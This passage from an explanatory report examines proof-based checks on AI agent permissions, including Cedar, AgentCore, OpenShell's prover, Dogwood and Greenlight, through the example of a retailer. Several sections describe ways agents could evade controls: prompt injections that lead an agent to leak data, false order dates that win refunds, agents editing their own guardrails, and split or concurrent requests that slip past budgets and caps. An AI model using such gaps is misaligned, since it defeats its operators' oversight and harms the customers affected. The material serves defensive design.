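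*How We Built Cedar* also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying for the retailer is an error in the production code for the operator `in`, which checks whether an agent belongs to a team. The rule that lets support agents issue refunds depends on this operator, so a wrong result could make the gateway's decision contradict a correct proof about the policy. The random tests never produced an input that revealed the error, but the developers fixed it before they made Cedar open source.

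Good test inputs are hard to generate. At one point, more than a third of the conditions in the generated policies were just the word "true" or "false", which tests very little. A new generator reduced this to about a tenth. The number of tests has also grown. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, says that Cedar now undergoes about 100 million comparison tests every night. More tests are more likely to expose a rare error, but only if the generator can produce inputs that trigger it. The early tests missed crashes on badly formed policies, for example, because the generator only made well-formed ones.

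AWS also used proofs to rebuild the engine that enforces its older policy language. Over four years, Chakarov and colleagues wrote a specification of how the old engine behaved, wrote a new engine, and proved that the new engine met the specification. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine in the background on real requests and compared its decisions with the old engine's.

The old and new engines sometimes made different decisions because the specification had missed subtleties of the old engine's behaviour. The proofs could not reveal this, since they only showed that the new engine matched the specification. It took eight versions for the two engines to agree on every one of 10^15 real requests. AWS put the new engine into service in 2024 and reports that it is three times faster and caused no incidents.

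A company with a new set of agents has no such history to test against. The retailer could still run a new policy in the background for a few weeks, but someone would have to review its decisions to know which were right.

### Proving the analyses correct

The software that turns Cedar policies into formulas can also contain errors. Torlak wrote SymCert so that developers could build policy analyses and prove them correct from shared parts. She used it to verify five analyses from an AWS service:

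- whether a policy denies every request
- whether a policy allows every request
- whether one policy allows everything that another allows
- whether two policies allow exactly the same requests
- whether two policies have no allowed request in common

Once the shared parts were ready, all five took one working day. Writing the programs took less than an hour, and the proofs took seven hours.

An earlier attempt had produced about 8,000 lines of proof for only part of the language, and the proof was fragile and hard to maintain. SymCert instead divides the main claim into two simpler ones. Consider the condition that a refund is at most $200, or 20,000 cents:

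- **Interpretability:** translating the condition with the amount unknown and then filling in 15,000 gives the same result as filling in 15,000 first and then translating.
- **Reducibility:** if all the values are known before the translation, the result is the same as Cedar's own.

So whatever values the solver chooses, the formula gives the same answer as Cedar. The developers prove both claims separately for each basic operation, such as comparing two numbers, and then reuse those proofs everywhere. This makes it easier to keep up with changes to the language. When Cedar gained dates and durations, a developer who was new to Lean extended SymCert in eight days.

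The method still requires a lot of expert work. SymCert has about 2,200 lines of programs and 21,700 lines of proofs. The retailer would not have to repeat that work, because the programs and proofs are public and apply to any policy that matches its schema.

The speed tests are less informative about large companies. Torlak ran 448 queries on a document-sharing application in a total of seven seconds on an ordinary computer. But that application, the largest of the eight examples, had only 15 policies. Queries may take much longer at a company with thousands of rules.

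The proofs depend on the solver being correct, but solvers can have bugs. Winterer and Su (2024) consider Z3 and cvc5 very reliable, but they note that developers have fixed hundreds of correctness and performance bugs that random testing found in the two solvers. They also give an example of a critical soundness bug in cvc5. The officer can detect a false counterexample by running that request through Cedar, but this check isn't available when the solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists. Solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check, but this takes extra time.

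### Evidence from outside AWS

Nearly all of these results come from AWS employees writing about AWS products. Outsiders can inspect and rerun Cedar's code, models and proofs, but they cannot check Zelkova's production figures because Zelkova is an internal service.

Other vendors have published less. *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach* (2025) notes that researchers have covered AWS's tools well but given little attention to those of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. *Supercharging Plant Configurations using Z3* reports about a billion small Z3 queries a day for Azure, but these check network settings, not authorization policies. This is evidence that solvers can run reliably at this scale, but not that they catch mistakes in permissions.

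Some groups outside AWS have built similar tools. Stedi, a software company that runs on AWS, wrote its own policy checker using most of the published Zelkova translation, so the method doesn't depend on AWS's private code. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) mentions Quacky, a program that counts how many requests a policy permits. A count could help the retailer notice when an edit makes a rule a thousand times broader, even if the edit breaks no stated invariant.

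In AWS, separate policies can apply to the user, the resource and the whole organization, and all of them can affect the same request. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) describes another tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, which models these policies together. The paper reports finding no earlier work that verified how information could flow between connected devices under their cloud policies.

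These tools are good evidence that the technique works for people other than its developers. They don't show how many leaks Block Public Access has prevented, or how often customers archive a finding they should have acted on. AWS's papers report query counts, running times and bugs, so the evidence for speed and reliability is much stronger than the evidence for fewer security failures.

### Permissions that agents change

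The published results concern policies that stay fixed while the solver examines them. If agents changed permissions as part of their work, speed would probably not be the main obstacle. If each of the retailer's 3,000 agents made five changes a day and the officer checked each change against 20 invariants, the solver would run 300,000 queries a day. At 40 milliseconds each, roughly the slowest median in Torlak's examples, they would take about three hours and twenty minutes on one computer.

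Changes that arrive at the same time would be harder to check. Suppose one rule forbids support agents from reading the payroll file, and no rule permits it. An agent asks to delete the forbid rule because it seems redundant. Meanwhile, another agent asks for a rule that lets everyone read the finance folder, which contains the payroll file. Each edit is safe on its own, since deny by default protects the file in the first case and the forbid rule protects it in the second. But if the gateway checks both edits against the current policy and accepts them, every support agent can read the file. To prevent this, the gateway has to check edits one after another, each against the policy that results from the last.

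An agent could also change the controls themselves. AWS's *Using Amazon S3 Block Public Access* warns that someone who is allowed to edit a bucket's policy could give themselves permission to turn off Block Public Access for that bucket. The edited policy passes the check because it is not public. They could then turn the control off and attach a policy that opens the bucket to everyone.

Administrators can prevent this by applying the control to the whole account, where a single bucket's policy cannot turn it off. The retailer could similarly add an invariant that no agent may change the gateway's settings or the list of invariants. Every later edit would have to satisfy that invariant, and only people could remove it.

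## How are these checks applied to AI agents?

AgentCore Policy is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running AI agents. It uses Cedar to allow or deny tool calls and to check the rules in advance, and it suits agents like the retailer's, which act through a fixed set of tools. NVIDIA is developing a prover for agents that write and run their own programs. Such agents often discover partway through a task that they need access nobody foresaw, so NVIDIA's developers have also tried to let software approve some requests for new permissions.

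### One refund through AgentCore

Suppose the retailer's refund service connects to its agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools. The service's description gives the tool's name and its inputs, such as an order number, an order date and an amount. AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from such descriptions, so the retailer doesn't have to write one. If a language model drafts the rules from an administrator's plain-language description, AgentCore validates the draft against the schema and catches any reference to a tool or input that doesn't exist.

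When a support agent starts work, it requests a list of tools from the gateway. At that point the gateway has the agent's identity but not the values that later calls will contain. Cedar can partly evaluate a policy with those values missing. If the policy would refuse every possible call to a tool, the gateway leaves that tool off the list. The support agent therefore sees the refund tool, because the policy allows some refunds, but not the payroll tool. This means the agent wastes less time on calls that cannot succeed. AWS argues that it also removes a whole class of risk, since a model can't try to call a tool it hasn't been told about. The security gain is probably small, because a prompt injection could name the tool and the gateway would refuse the call anyway.

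A customer asks for a $150 refund on last week's order. The model writes a call to the refund service, a rule permits the refund, and the gateway passes the call on.

The agent's identity comes from the signed token, but the model writes the inputs, so the policy can only limit them. A limit's effect depends on what the tool does with the value. The refund service pays out the amount in the call, so if the model writes $150 to stay under the $200 limit, the service refunds only $150.

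One of AWS's example rules forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The gateway supplies the current time, but the model writes the order date. If the refund service finds the order by its number and ignores the date, an agent could get a four-month-old order refunded by writing last week's date. AWS's rule against bulk discounts on limited-edition products has the same weakness, because it relies on the product types listed in the call. The solver would not report either problem, since a request with false inputs looks like any other permitted request. The retailer could fix the first problem by having the refund service check the date against its own records.

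### Checks before a policy takes effect

When an administrator attaches a policy to a gateway, AgentCore analyses all the rules together. If it detects a likely mistake, it rejects the change and describes the problem. AWS gives these examples:

- One rule permits refunds only if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum, so it can never apply. The author meant "or".
- Another permits bulk discounts if the order has at least 100 items, or fewer than 100 items, or comes from a Platinum customer. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so everyone gets the discount.
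- A pair of rules conflict. One permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Since forbid overrides permit, the first rule has no effect.

These checks don't require anyone to write an invariant, because a rule that does nothing or allows everything is usually a mistake whatever the company wants. But they miss many other mistakes. The retailer's edit that allowed a $40 refund on a 400-day-old order would pass, because each of its rules applies to some requests but not all, and neither completely cancels the other.

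The officer could catch that edit by comparing the old and new versions with AWS's command-line tool, which gives a result for each action. For AWS's edit that let through an order of 73 limited-edition items, the tool reports that the refund rules are equivalent and the discount rules are more permissive. An editor who meant to tighten the discount rules would notice the mistake at once. The result is less useful when the editor meant to loosen them, because it doesn't show whether they are now looser than intended. To check that, the officer would need a further query, like the one that excluded the intended refunds.

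### Agents that run their own programs

A rule about a tool call can be only as detailed as the tool's inputs. If a tool runs any script an agent writes, the gateway can allow or refuse the script but cannot determine what it will do. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes Rex, a runtime in which a script can reach the computer only through operations that Rex provides, such as opening or writing a file. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy before running it. If the policy allows only opening and reading files, an attempt to write one returns an error. Rex enforces policies but doesn't prove anything about them in advance.

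*OpenShell* describes NVIDIA's open-source runtime of the same name, which runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, even on programs the agent writes or starts itself. OpenShell splits a gateway's job between a supervisor outside the sandbox, which checks each outgoing request, and the OpenShell Gateway, which manages the policies of many sandboxes. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and access tokens, and inserts them into a request only after it passes the supervisor's checks.

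The policy prover translates the permissions into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. For a network request, the unknowns include the program that makes the request and the host and port it connects to. If the supervisor can inspect the traffic, the unknowns also include the path and the HTTP method, such as GET for reading a page or POST and PUT for sending data. On a raw connection, the supervisor can identify only the program and the destination, so it cannot allow reading while blocking writing.

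In March 2026, OpenShell developer Alex Watson, who uses the name zredlined on the code-sharing site GitHub, proposed a first version of the prover in *feat(prover): add OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP)* (zredlined, 2026). It was designed to answer two questions, the first being whether data can leave the sandbox. The prover looks for a route from the files an agent can read to any channel it can use to send data. At the retailer, it should report a purchasing agent that can read confidential supplier contracts and also post messages on a public forum.

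The second question was whether an agent can write when the policy's author meant it only to read. Suppose the retailer lets an agent send only GET requests to GitHub, but the sandbox also contains git, a program with its own protocol for uploading code. If the supervisor cannot inspect that protocol and the agent's access token allows writing, the agent can still change the code. An officer reading the rules could easily miss this gap because it depends on how git works and what the token allows. In *feat(prover): OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, zredlined writes that the base version therefore models what individual programs can do and what GitHub access tokens allow.

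Most useful agents have to send something somewhere, so the answer to the first question will often be yes. Once an agent is running, asking what a proposed change would add is usually more informative.

### When an agent asks for more access

OpenShell fixes an agent's file and process limits when it creates the sandbox, but, as NVIDIA explains, the network rules can change while the agent works. This allows an agent to ask for access during a task. Suppose a purchasing agent spends the night comparing suppliers and tries to read a catalogue on a site that its policy doesn't cover. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes what happens next:

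1. The supervisor refuses the request and returns an error with the host, port, program, method and path, along with directions for requesting access.
2. The agent reads the directions and its current policy, then submits a new rule. A good one permits one method on the narrowest suitable path.
3. The OpenShell Gateway holds the rule until a developer has reviewed it.
4. If the developer approves it, the supervisor loads the new policy without restarting the sandbox, and the agent tries again. If the developer rejects it, the agent receives the reason and can submit a narrower rule.

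The developer approves the rule itself, and the agent's explanation is only background. This is a sensible precaution, since a prompt injection could lead an agent to write a persuasive explanation for a dangerous rule. Even when an approved rule permits a host name, OpenShell blocks the connection if that name leads to a private address inside the company, unless a developer has explicitly added the address.

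OpenShell can also draft rules from its record of refused requests, without the agent's help. The whole feature is off by default.

In a demonstration of the first version in May 2026, zredlined (2026) had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, request permission to write a file to GitHub. The full cycle took about two minutes, with a person approving the rule. That is tolerable for one agent, but a person approving rules for 3,000 agents would face the same volume problem as a person approving their actions.

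### Automatic approval

Later that month, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop*, proposed that the prover should examine each requested rule before a person does. It compares the policy before and after the change and reports a finding if:

- a program could use a credential, such as an access token, at a host and port it couldn't reach before
- a program that already had such access could use a new HTTP method, such as PUT
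- a program whose traffic the supervisor cannot inspect could reach a host for which the sandbox has a credential
- a program could reach a special range of local addresses where cloud platforms hand out credentials

Automatic approval is off by default in the OpenShell Gateway. If an administrator turns it on, the Gateway takes about a second to approve a change that has no new findings, and it sends every other change to a person. Each automatic approval leaves a log entry that an officer could review.

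An earlier draft graded the findings by severity. zredlined dropped the grades and a separate test of how narrow a rule was, because the test gave inconsistent results for different ways of writing rules. Grading would also have required knowing the agent's task, since permission to write to GitHub is normal for an agent that publishes software but suspicious for one that only analyses it.

In a demonstration on 28 May, Codex first asked to read a public file on GitHub without a credential. The prover reported no findings, and the new policy was active 0.7 seconds after the request. Codex then asked to write a file with a credential. The prover reported findings for this request, so it waited for approval, which a script gave in place of a person. The new policy was active 6.5 seconds after the request. The whole demonstration took 73.5 seconds.

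Codex's second request named only a download tool called curl, but the findings listed Codex itself as also gaining access. A reviewer who relied on the agent's description would have missed this. Because a script gave the approval, the demonstration doesn't show how well people judge such requests.

The findings also have a serious gap, because none of them covers data leaving the sandbox. Suppose a supplier's catalogue contains a prompt injection, and the purchasing agent asks for permission to send POST requests to an unknown website. The sandbox has no credential for that site, and the supervisor can inspect the traffic, so by these definitions the prover would report nothing. With automatic approval on, the agent could then send the site any contract it can read. Even a GET request can carry data out in the web address. The March version's first question was aimed at this kind of leak.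 Until the approval check includes it, the retailer would be unwise to turn on automatic approval for any sandbox that holds confidential files.

### A maximum policy and a budget for added reach

A company could close much of this gap by deciding in advance which destinations its agents may ever reach. In June 2026, zredlined (2026), in *feat(policy): spike policy envelope and narrowness prover*, tested this idea in an experimental version of the prover. A security team approves a maximum policy once. When an agent requests a rule, the prover considers the policy that would result, called the candidate, and runs two queries:

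```
outside the maximum:  candidate and not maximum
added reach:          candidate and not current
```

These two queries have the same form as the "new and not old" query that compares two versions of the refund policy. If no values satisfy the first query, the candidate allows nothing beyond the maximum. If any values satisfy the second, the request would add to the agent's current access, and the software scores how much.

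The score depends on the form of the rule, not on how many requests it allows. A rule for one exact path scores low, and a rule with a wildcard scores higher. Replacing inspected access with a raw connection scores especially high, because the supervisor could no longer control methods and paths.

For example, the retailer's maximum policy might let purchasing agents read any page on the site of an approved supplier, and send POST requests only to paths that begin with `/orders/`. Suppose a rule for one exact path costs 1 point, a rule for every path on a site costs 10, and the budget is 5 points per request:

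| Requested rule | Inside the maximum? | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's page `/catalogue/2027` | Yes | 1 | Automatic approval |
| Read every page on the supplier's site | Yes | 10 | A person decides |
| Open a raw connection to the supplier's site | No | Not needed | A person decides |
| Send data to an unknown website | No | Not needed | A person decides |

The raw connection is outside the maximum, even though it goes to an approved supplier. The maximum covers only inspected requests to the supplier's site, and a raw connection could carry anything.

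An agent could get around a budget of 5 by asking for 50 exact paths one after another, because the prover compares each request with the current policy and would count only 1 point each time. The retailer could instead measure added reach from the policy the agent had at the start of its task. The maximum doesn't have this problem, since no series of approved requests can go beyond it. The officer should therefore set the maximum to what the company could accept if agents obtained all of it, and use the budget mainly to slow them down.

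The experimental prover returned "Unsupported" for several kinds of policies, including those with deny rules, conditions on the query text in a web address, or ranges of network addresses. A request with this result can't be approved automatically, so a person has to review it. The prover also didn't support MCP tools, which would matter a great deal to the retailer, whose agents do most of their work through tool calls.

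Mistakes in the translation are more dangerous, because they can produce a wrong approval. A solver cannot detect them, since it only checks the formula it receives. For example, a reviewer pointed out that permission to listen on a WebSocket, a two-way web connection, should not imply permission to send on it. zredlined corrected this, and the prover had 64 automated tests at that stage. Cedar's translation is backed by a machine-checked proof, which is stronger evidence than tests.

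OpenShell may soon benefit from that work. In *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, Raman (November 2026) explained that the project is adopting Cedar because policy comparison is decidable in it, it is an open industry standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, whose decisions depend on earlier actions. Cedar's translation already handles forbid rules, which would fill one of the gaps in the June experiment.

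### What is in use in late 2026

These tools are at very different stages of development:

| Tool or feature | Status |
|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy | In production, as part of an AWS product |
| Google's verifier for CEL policies | Released in August 2026 |
| OpenShell | Early releases; a preview in one commercial product |
| OpenShell's check against a maximum | A listed component of OpenShell by October 2026 |
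| Automatic approval of permission requests | Draft code on 28 May 2026 |
| Budgets for added reach | Experimental draft in June 2026 |

The commercial product in the third row is OpenShift AI 3.5, from the business software company Red Hat. It includes OpenShell's sandboxes as a "Developer Preview". NVIDIA's *Tutorials* give OpenShell's latest version as 0.1.8, an early version number. In October, NVIDIA (2026) described the prover as one of OpenShell's four main components and said it checks that permissions stay within a limit the organization sets. The maximum policy in the June experiment is the same idea.

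NVIDIA's researchers have continued to work on permission requests. In September, *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) presented the prover as a continuation of AWS's work on proofs about cloud policies. Two weeks earlier, the same research group had described automatic approval by AI for long-running agents as an "adversarial prototype". A reviewing model could consider a task's context, which the prover cannot, but it would be another language model that an attacker could try to mislead.

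There are few measurements of how well any of this works. AWS's account of AgentCore Policy explains which errors the checks can detect but not how many they have caught. The performance figures in NVIDIA's October announcement concern hardware. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave found sandboxes started more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's new processor as on a leading conventional one. zredlined's May and June proposals contain test results and a demonstration, but no trial with many agents doing real work.

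Such a trial would need to measure how many requests the software can approve without a person, and how many of those approvals are mistakes. If the retailer's 3,000 agents each asked for new access five times a day, reviewing all 15,000 requests at a minute each would take 250 hours, or the full working day of about 31 people. Two people could review the remaining 750 requests if the software could safely approve 95% of them, but the retailer would need 16 people if it could approve only half.

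## Can rules about sequences of actions still be verified?

A support agent at the retailer reads customer records to answer questions and emails couriers to trace lost parcels. The policy permits both reading records and sending email. If a prompt injection makes the agent read 500 customer records and then email them to a stranger, every call passes the gateway's check, because Cedar evaluates each request on its own. The harm depends on the order of the calls, since an email sent before the agent had read anything could not have contained the records.

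The retailer could give the two tools to different kinds of agent, and Cedar's analysis could then prove that no kind has both. But an agent that traces parcels needs both. Many ordinary business rules also concern the order of actions or their totals. *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do...It's When They Can Do It!* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should be allowed to email a summary to a group only after finishing it. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) adds an agent that looks up a customer and then transfers money to an account number it made up, one that keeps trading past a risk limit, and one that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds.

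### Dogwood

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source policy language that extends Cedar with conditions about the past. AgentCore Policy supports it, and every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. A rule against the leak could look like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"readCustomer"::response{ eventResource: resource }
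};
```

Once an agent has read a customer record, the gateway blocks that agent's emails for the next 24 hours. The word "response" means that the agent has already received the record. The part in braces limits the search to events at the same gateway.

InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* and AWS's *Temporal policies* describe five kinds of condition:

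| Condition | What it tests | A possible rule for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Formerly | Whether a matching event happened in a time window | No refund unless the agent looked up the order in the last hour |
| Since | Whether something has stayed true since an earlier event | A refund over $150 needs an approval that no other refund has used |
| Count | How many matching events there were | At most 20 refunds an hour |
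| Count distinct | How many different values there were | Records of at most 50 different customers a day |
| Sum | A running total | At most $5,000 in refunds a day |

All of these are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. Formulas in this logic can refer to earlier moments ("temporal"), limit how long ago they were ("metric"), and use variables for data such as amounts and names ("first-order").

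A condition can also compare a value in the current call with one from an earlier call. The retailer can use this against false order dates, by requiring the date in a refund call to match what the order system returned:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issueRefund", resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"lookupOrder"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.orderId: context.input.orderId,
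    output.orderDate: context.input.orderDate
  }
};
```

The model still writes the date, but the gateway refuses the refund unless an order lookup in the last hour returned that order number with that date. An AWS example uses the same technique to permit a transfer only to an account that appeared in a recent balance check.

When a call arrives, the policy engine evaluates each temporal condition against the recorded events and adds the result to the request's context. Cedar then decides the request as usual. The whole process takes longer than a plain Cedar decision, and the time can grow with the length of the event log. AWS limits each policy engine to 25 temporal policies, each policy to three temporal operators, and each time window to 24 hours.

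The decision is also only as reliable as the log it is based on. InfoQ reports that anyone who runs Dogwood outside AWS's service needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a strict separation between customers' histories.

### Three transfers at the same time

Agents often make several calls at once, and a rule that works for one call at a time can then fail. Suppose a rule caps transfers at $5,000, and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has finished. InfoQ describes AWS's analysis of this case, in which the outcome depends on whether the rule adds up responses (finished transfers) or requests:

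| Transfer | Total if the rule sums responses | Total if the rule sums requests |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
| Second | $0, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| Third | $0, allowed | $6,000, denied |

A rule that sums responses lets $6,000 through. It differs by one word from the rule that sums requests, and both work correctly in a test that waits for each transfer to finish. The total of requests includes the current one because, according to AWS, a condition about the same action also counts the call that the gateway is deciding whether to allow. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sums requests in its example of a $50,000 cap over 12 hours. Summing requests is the cautious choice because a transfer counts towards the cap even if the bank later rejects it.

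AWS's example of one-time approval appears to have the same flaw. In the rules for an imaginary private bank, a trade of $25,000 or more needs an approval, and each approval should cover only one trade. The rule checks that no trade has finished since the approval, so an agent that requests two $30,000 trades at once could use one approval for both. Within each session, AWS makes authorization decisions one at a time, but the gateway can still make the second decision before the first trade has finished.

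If the rule said "request" instead of "response", the gateway would refuse every large trade, because the current trade would itself count as a request made after the approval. The bank could instead require that requests for large trades never outnumber approvals, but a rule that compares two counts is harder to analyse, for reasons given below.

AWS advises developers to wait for one action's response before sending a request that depends on it. This is good advice for a program with fixed steps, but at the retailer the language model may choose when to make its calls, and the gateway exists because nobody can rely on the model's choices.

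### Why Cedar's analysis no longer applies

At release, Cedar's analysis tools did not support temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that AWS therefore made Dogwood a separate language, so that people who use only Cedar can still analyze their policies.

Temporal rules are hard to verify because they depend on an unlimited amount of data. To analyse the retailer's original refund rule, a solver needs to consider one amount, one order age and one agent's teams, whereas for a daily cap it needs to consider every possible list of earlier refunds, of any length. This is a harder version of the problem that led Cedar's developers to reject conditions on every member of a list.

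Comparing two versions of a temporal policy is harder still, because each decision changes the history on which later decisions depend. If the new version allows a call that the old one refused, the two histories differ from then on. This is how the wider file-deletion permission in Shivakumar and colleagues' *Agenra* paper could end up blocking legitimate work.

The officer can still prove some properties by treating each temporal condition as an unknown that may be true or false. If "no support agent can read payroll" holds for every combination of these unknowns, it holds for every history. This analysis is sound but not complete, because the solver may report a violation that depends on a combination no real history could produce.

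Writing temporal conditions only in forbid rules is simpler because adding a forbid rule, unlike adding a permit rule, can never allow a request that the policy previously denied. The officer can therefore prove from the plain Cedar rules alone what no agent can do, then add temporal forbid rules without invalidating the proofs.

AWS's rules for the imaginary bank show how useful even a rough analysis would be. AWS wrote them mostly as permit rules, and as printed they contain several mistakes:

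- The rule that should cap trades at $60,000 adds up a field from price look-ups, not the value of trades.
- One rule should let the agent trade only if an advisor has interacted with it in the last 15 minutes. It permits trades "unless" the advisor has done so, which is the reverse.
- Five separate rules permit trades, and a request needs to satisfy only one of them. An agent with a fresh price quote could make a $30,000 trade without approval, whatever the other rules require.

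The last mistake is the most serious, and a solver could find it without knowing anything about the events. With each temporal condition as an unknown, the policy for trades is:

```
allowed = profile_matches or fresh_quote or under_cap
          or cost < 25000 or approved or advisor_absent
```

The officer asks for a request that satisfies "allowed and cost >= 25000 and not approved". The solver can make "fresh_quote" true and everything else false. Finding the other two mistakes would require analyzing the contents of the temporal conditions.

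### Which rules about the past can a computer analyse?

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) presents a theory of what a gateway can enforce and what a computer can prove about the gateway's rules in advance. In this theory, the gateway receives each call before it happens, cannot undo a call it has allowed, and must never interfere with an agent that follows the policy.

Such a gateway can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point. "Never email anyone after the customer withdraws consent" qualifies, because the first forbidden email is the violation. "Every payment must eventually have a confirmation" doesn't, because if the gateway allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses the payment, it may stop an agent that was about to confirm. The retailer could instead enforce a stricter rule, that an agent may not make a second payment until it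 has confirmed the first. InfoQ lists rules about what must eventually happen among AWS's plans for Dogwood. By Ray's result, enforcing such rules would take more than a gateway that allows or refuses calls.

A rule may be easy for a gateway to enforce but impossible to analyse. Before relying on a policy, an officer would want to know whether it could ever refuse anything. Ray proves that even this basic question is undecidable if the policy can use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero.

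The proof uses a machine that Marvin Minsky studied in the 1960s. It has two counters and a numbered list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or subtracts one from it, unless the counter to be reduced is already zero, in which case the machine jumps to another instruction. This machine can simulate any Turing machine. One number can represent the symbols to the left of the tape head and another the symbols to the right, and a single large number can encode both along with the rest of the Turing machine's state. One counter holds this large number, and the other is scratch space for multiplying and dividing it.

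Ray turns this machine into a policy by making each tool call carry out one instruction and having the policy refuse a call exactly when the machine reaches its final instruction. An algorithm that could determine whether the policy ever refuses a call could also determine whether the machine ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. Unlike the 1976 theorem about the access matrix, this result holds even if permissions never change.

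The retailer might want two counters of this kind, one for refunds that await confirmation from the warehouse and one for open customer disputes. Both would go up and down, and a rule might require one of them to be zero. No tool is guaranteed to give an answer for every rule the retailer could write this way, although the retailer's particular rule may still be easy to analyse if it is simple.

Ray also describes a restricted class of policies for which a computer can always answer the question. It can express:

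- authentication before access, such as verifying a customer's identity before reading the order history
- a cap for each recipient, such as $500 in refunds per customer
- quotas for fixed periods, if a trusted clock labels each call with its period
- a ban on sending anything after someone revokes access
- a fixed set of overall quotas, such as limits on emails and on record look-ups

In this class, counters can only go up. Each condition may compare one counter, or one counter plus the current amount, with a fixed number, but not with another counter. Rules that keep a separate count for each customer may read only the current customer's count, and separate parts of the policy cannot read each other's memory.

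These restrictions make the analysis finite. For a cap of $500 per customer per day, counted in cents, the analysis needs only 50,002 values, one for each total from 0 to 50,000 and one for "over". Once the total passes 50,000, its exact value no longer matters because it can never come down. The analysis also needs to follow only one customer instead of half a million. One customer's total cannot affect another's, so any possible refusal would also be possible with that customer alone. Ray proves that the question is then in PSPACE, so a computer can always answer it, though the worst cases may take a very long time.

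The result depends on the ban on comparing counters. The number of refunds issued and the number confirmed only rise, but the difference between them, the number awaiting confirmation, goes up and down. If a policy can test whether the first two are equal, it can test whether the difference is zero, which brings back a counter that goes up and down. The repair to the bank's approval rule has this problem because it compares requests with approvals.

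Dogwood's caps also fall outside Ray's class because they use sliding windows. A total over "the past 12 hours" goes down whenever an old event drops out, while a total for a calendar day can only go up until it resets at midnight. AWS plans to add windows tied to clock time, according to InfoQ, which would bring some Dogwood rules closer to Ray's class but also make them weaker. With a daily cap of $500, an agent could refund $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after, while a sliding window would stop the second refund.

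### Greenlight's search over orders of calls

At the start of December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that applies automated reasoning to sequences of tool calls. According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a team first chooses which tools and network destinations its agent may use, and Greenlight denies all others by default. A language model then drafts rules from materials the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.

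Greenlight uses automated reasoning to check for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run at an AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents.

In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the industry analyst Frank Dickson says that Greenlight uses a solver to check every order in which the agent could call its tools, looking for one that breaks a rule. The rules may depend on what has already happened in the task. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

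An agent with 10 tools has 10^20 possible sequences of 20 calls, even without counting different inputs, which is too many to check one by one. A common alternative is induction, in which the solver checks that a statement is true at the start and that no permitted call can make it false. If both checks pass, the statement holds after any number of permitted calls.

For the retailer's email rule, the analysis could track a single yes-or-no fact, whether the agent has received customer data. It would then have to prove that the agent never sends an email while this fact is true. This holds at the start because the agent has sent nothing. Reading a record makes the fact true, and the gateway then refuses every email. The proof fails if the agent also has a reporting tool that returns customer data and the email rule doesn't mention that tool. The solver would then return a path of two calls,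 running a report and then sending an email.

The solver can find this path only if someone has recorded that reports contain customer data. According to CBINEWS, Dickson praised AWS's documentation for listing the assumptions behind each kind of result, even how numbers are rounded. Those he mentions would matter at the retailer:

- **Tools report correctly what they did.** If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover the mistake.
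- **The rules or the calls supply the necessary facts.** Greenlight cannot know that an employee is a manager unless one of them provides this information.
- **Values match only as someone wrote them.** A rule about the customer tier "Gold" may not apply to "GOLD".
- **The result covers only the runtime and gateway that the team named.** It does not show that the agent cannot reach another gateway.

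Some checks end without a conclusion. Ray's theorem implies that if the rules are expressive enough, any tool that checks them must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. Giving no answer is much better.

Induction can also fail to prove a simple rule that is safe. Suppose an agent may issue at most five refunds in a session, each of at most $100. The total can never exceed $500, but the solver cannot prove this by induction from the $500 limit alone. That limit allows a state in which the total is already $500 and the number of refunds is still zero, and another $100 refund would then bring the total to $600. The check is therefore inconclusive, even though no real session could reach that state. The proof works once someone, or the software, adds that the total is never more than $100 times the number of refunds.

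Greenlight therefore lets an officer learn about a mistake before a rule takes effect, which restores an important part of what Dogwood gave up. But its results can be inconclusive, whereas a query about a valid Cedar policy always has a definite answer if the solver finishes in time. The retailer should treat an inconclusive result as a failed check. It could then simplify the rule, for example by replacing a sliding quota with a fixed daily one.

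The service is also too new to judge by results. According to Pogorelec, the companies that plan to use it include Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit software. AWS plans to add support for multi-agent systems later.

### Following the data

The retailer's email rule can block harmless emails and miss leaks. Once an agent has read one customer's record, it cannot email a courier about a different customer's parcel for the rest of the day. But if a support agent summarizes the record for another agent, and that agent emails the summary, the rule misses the leak because the second agent's history contains no customer record.

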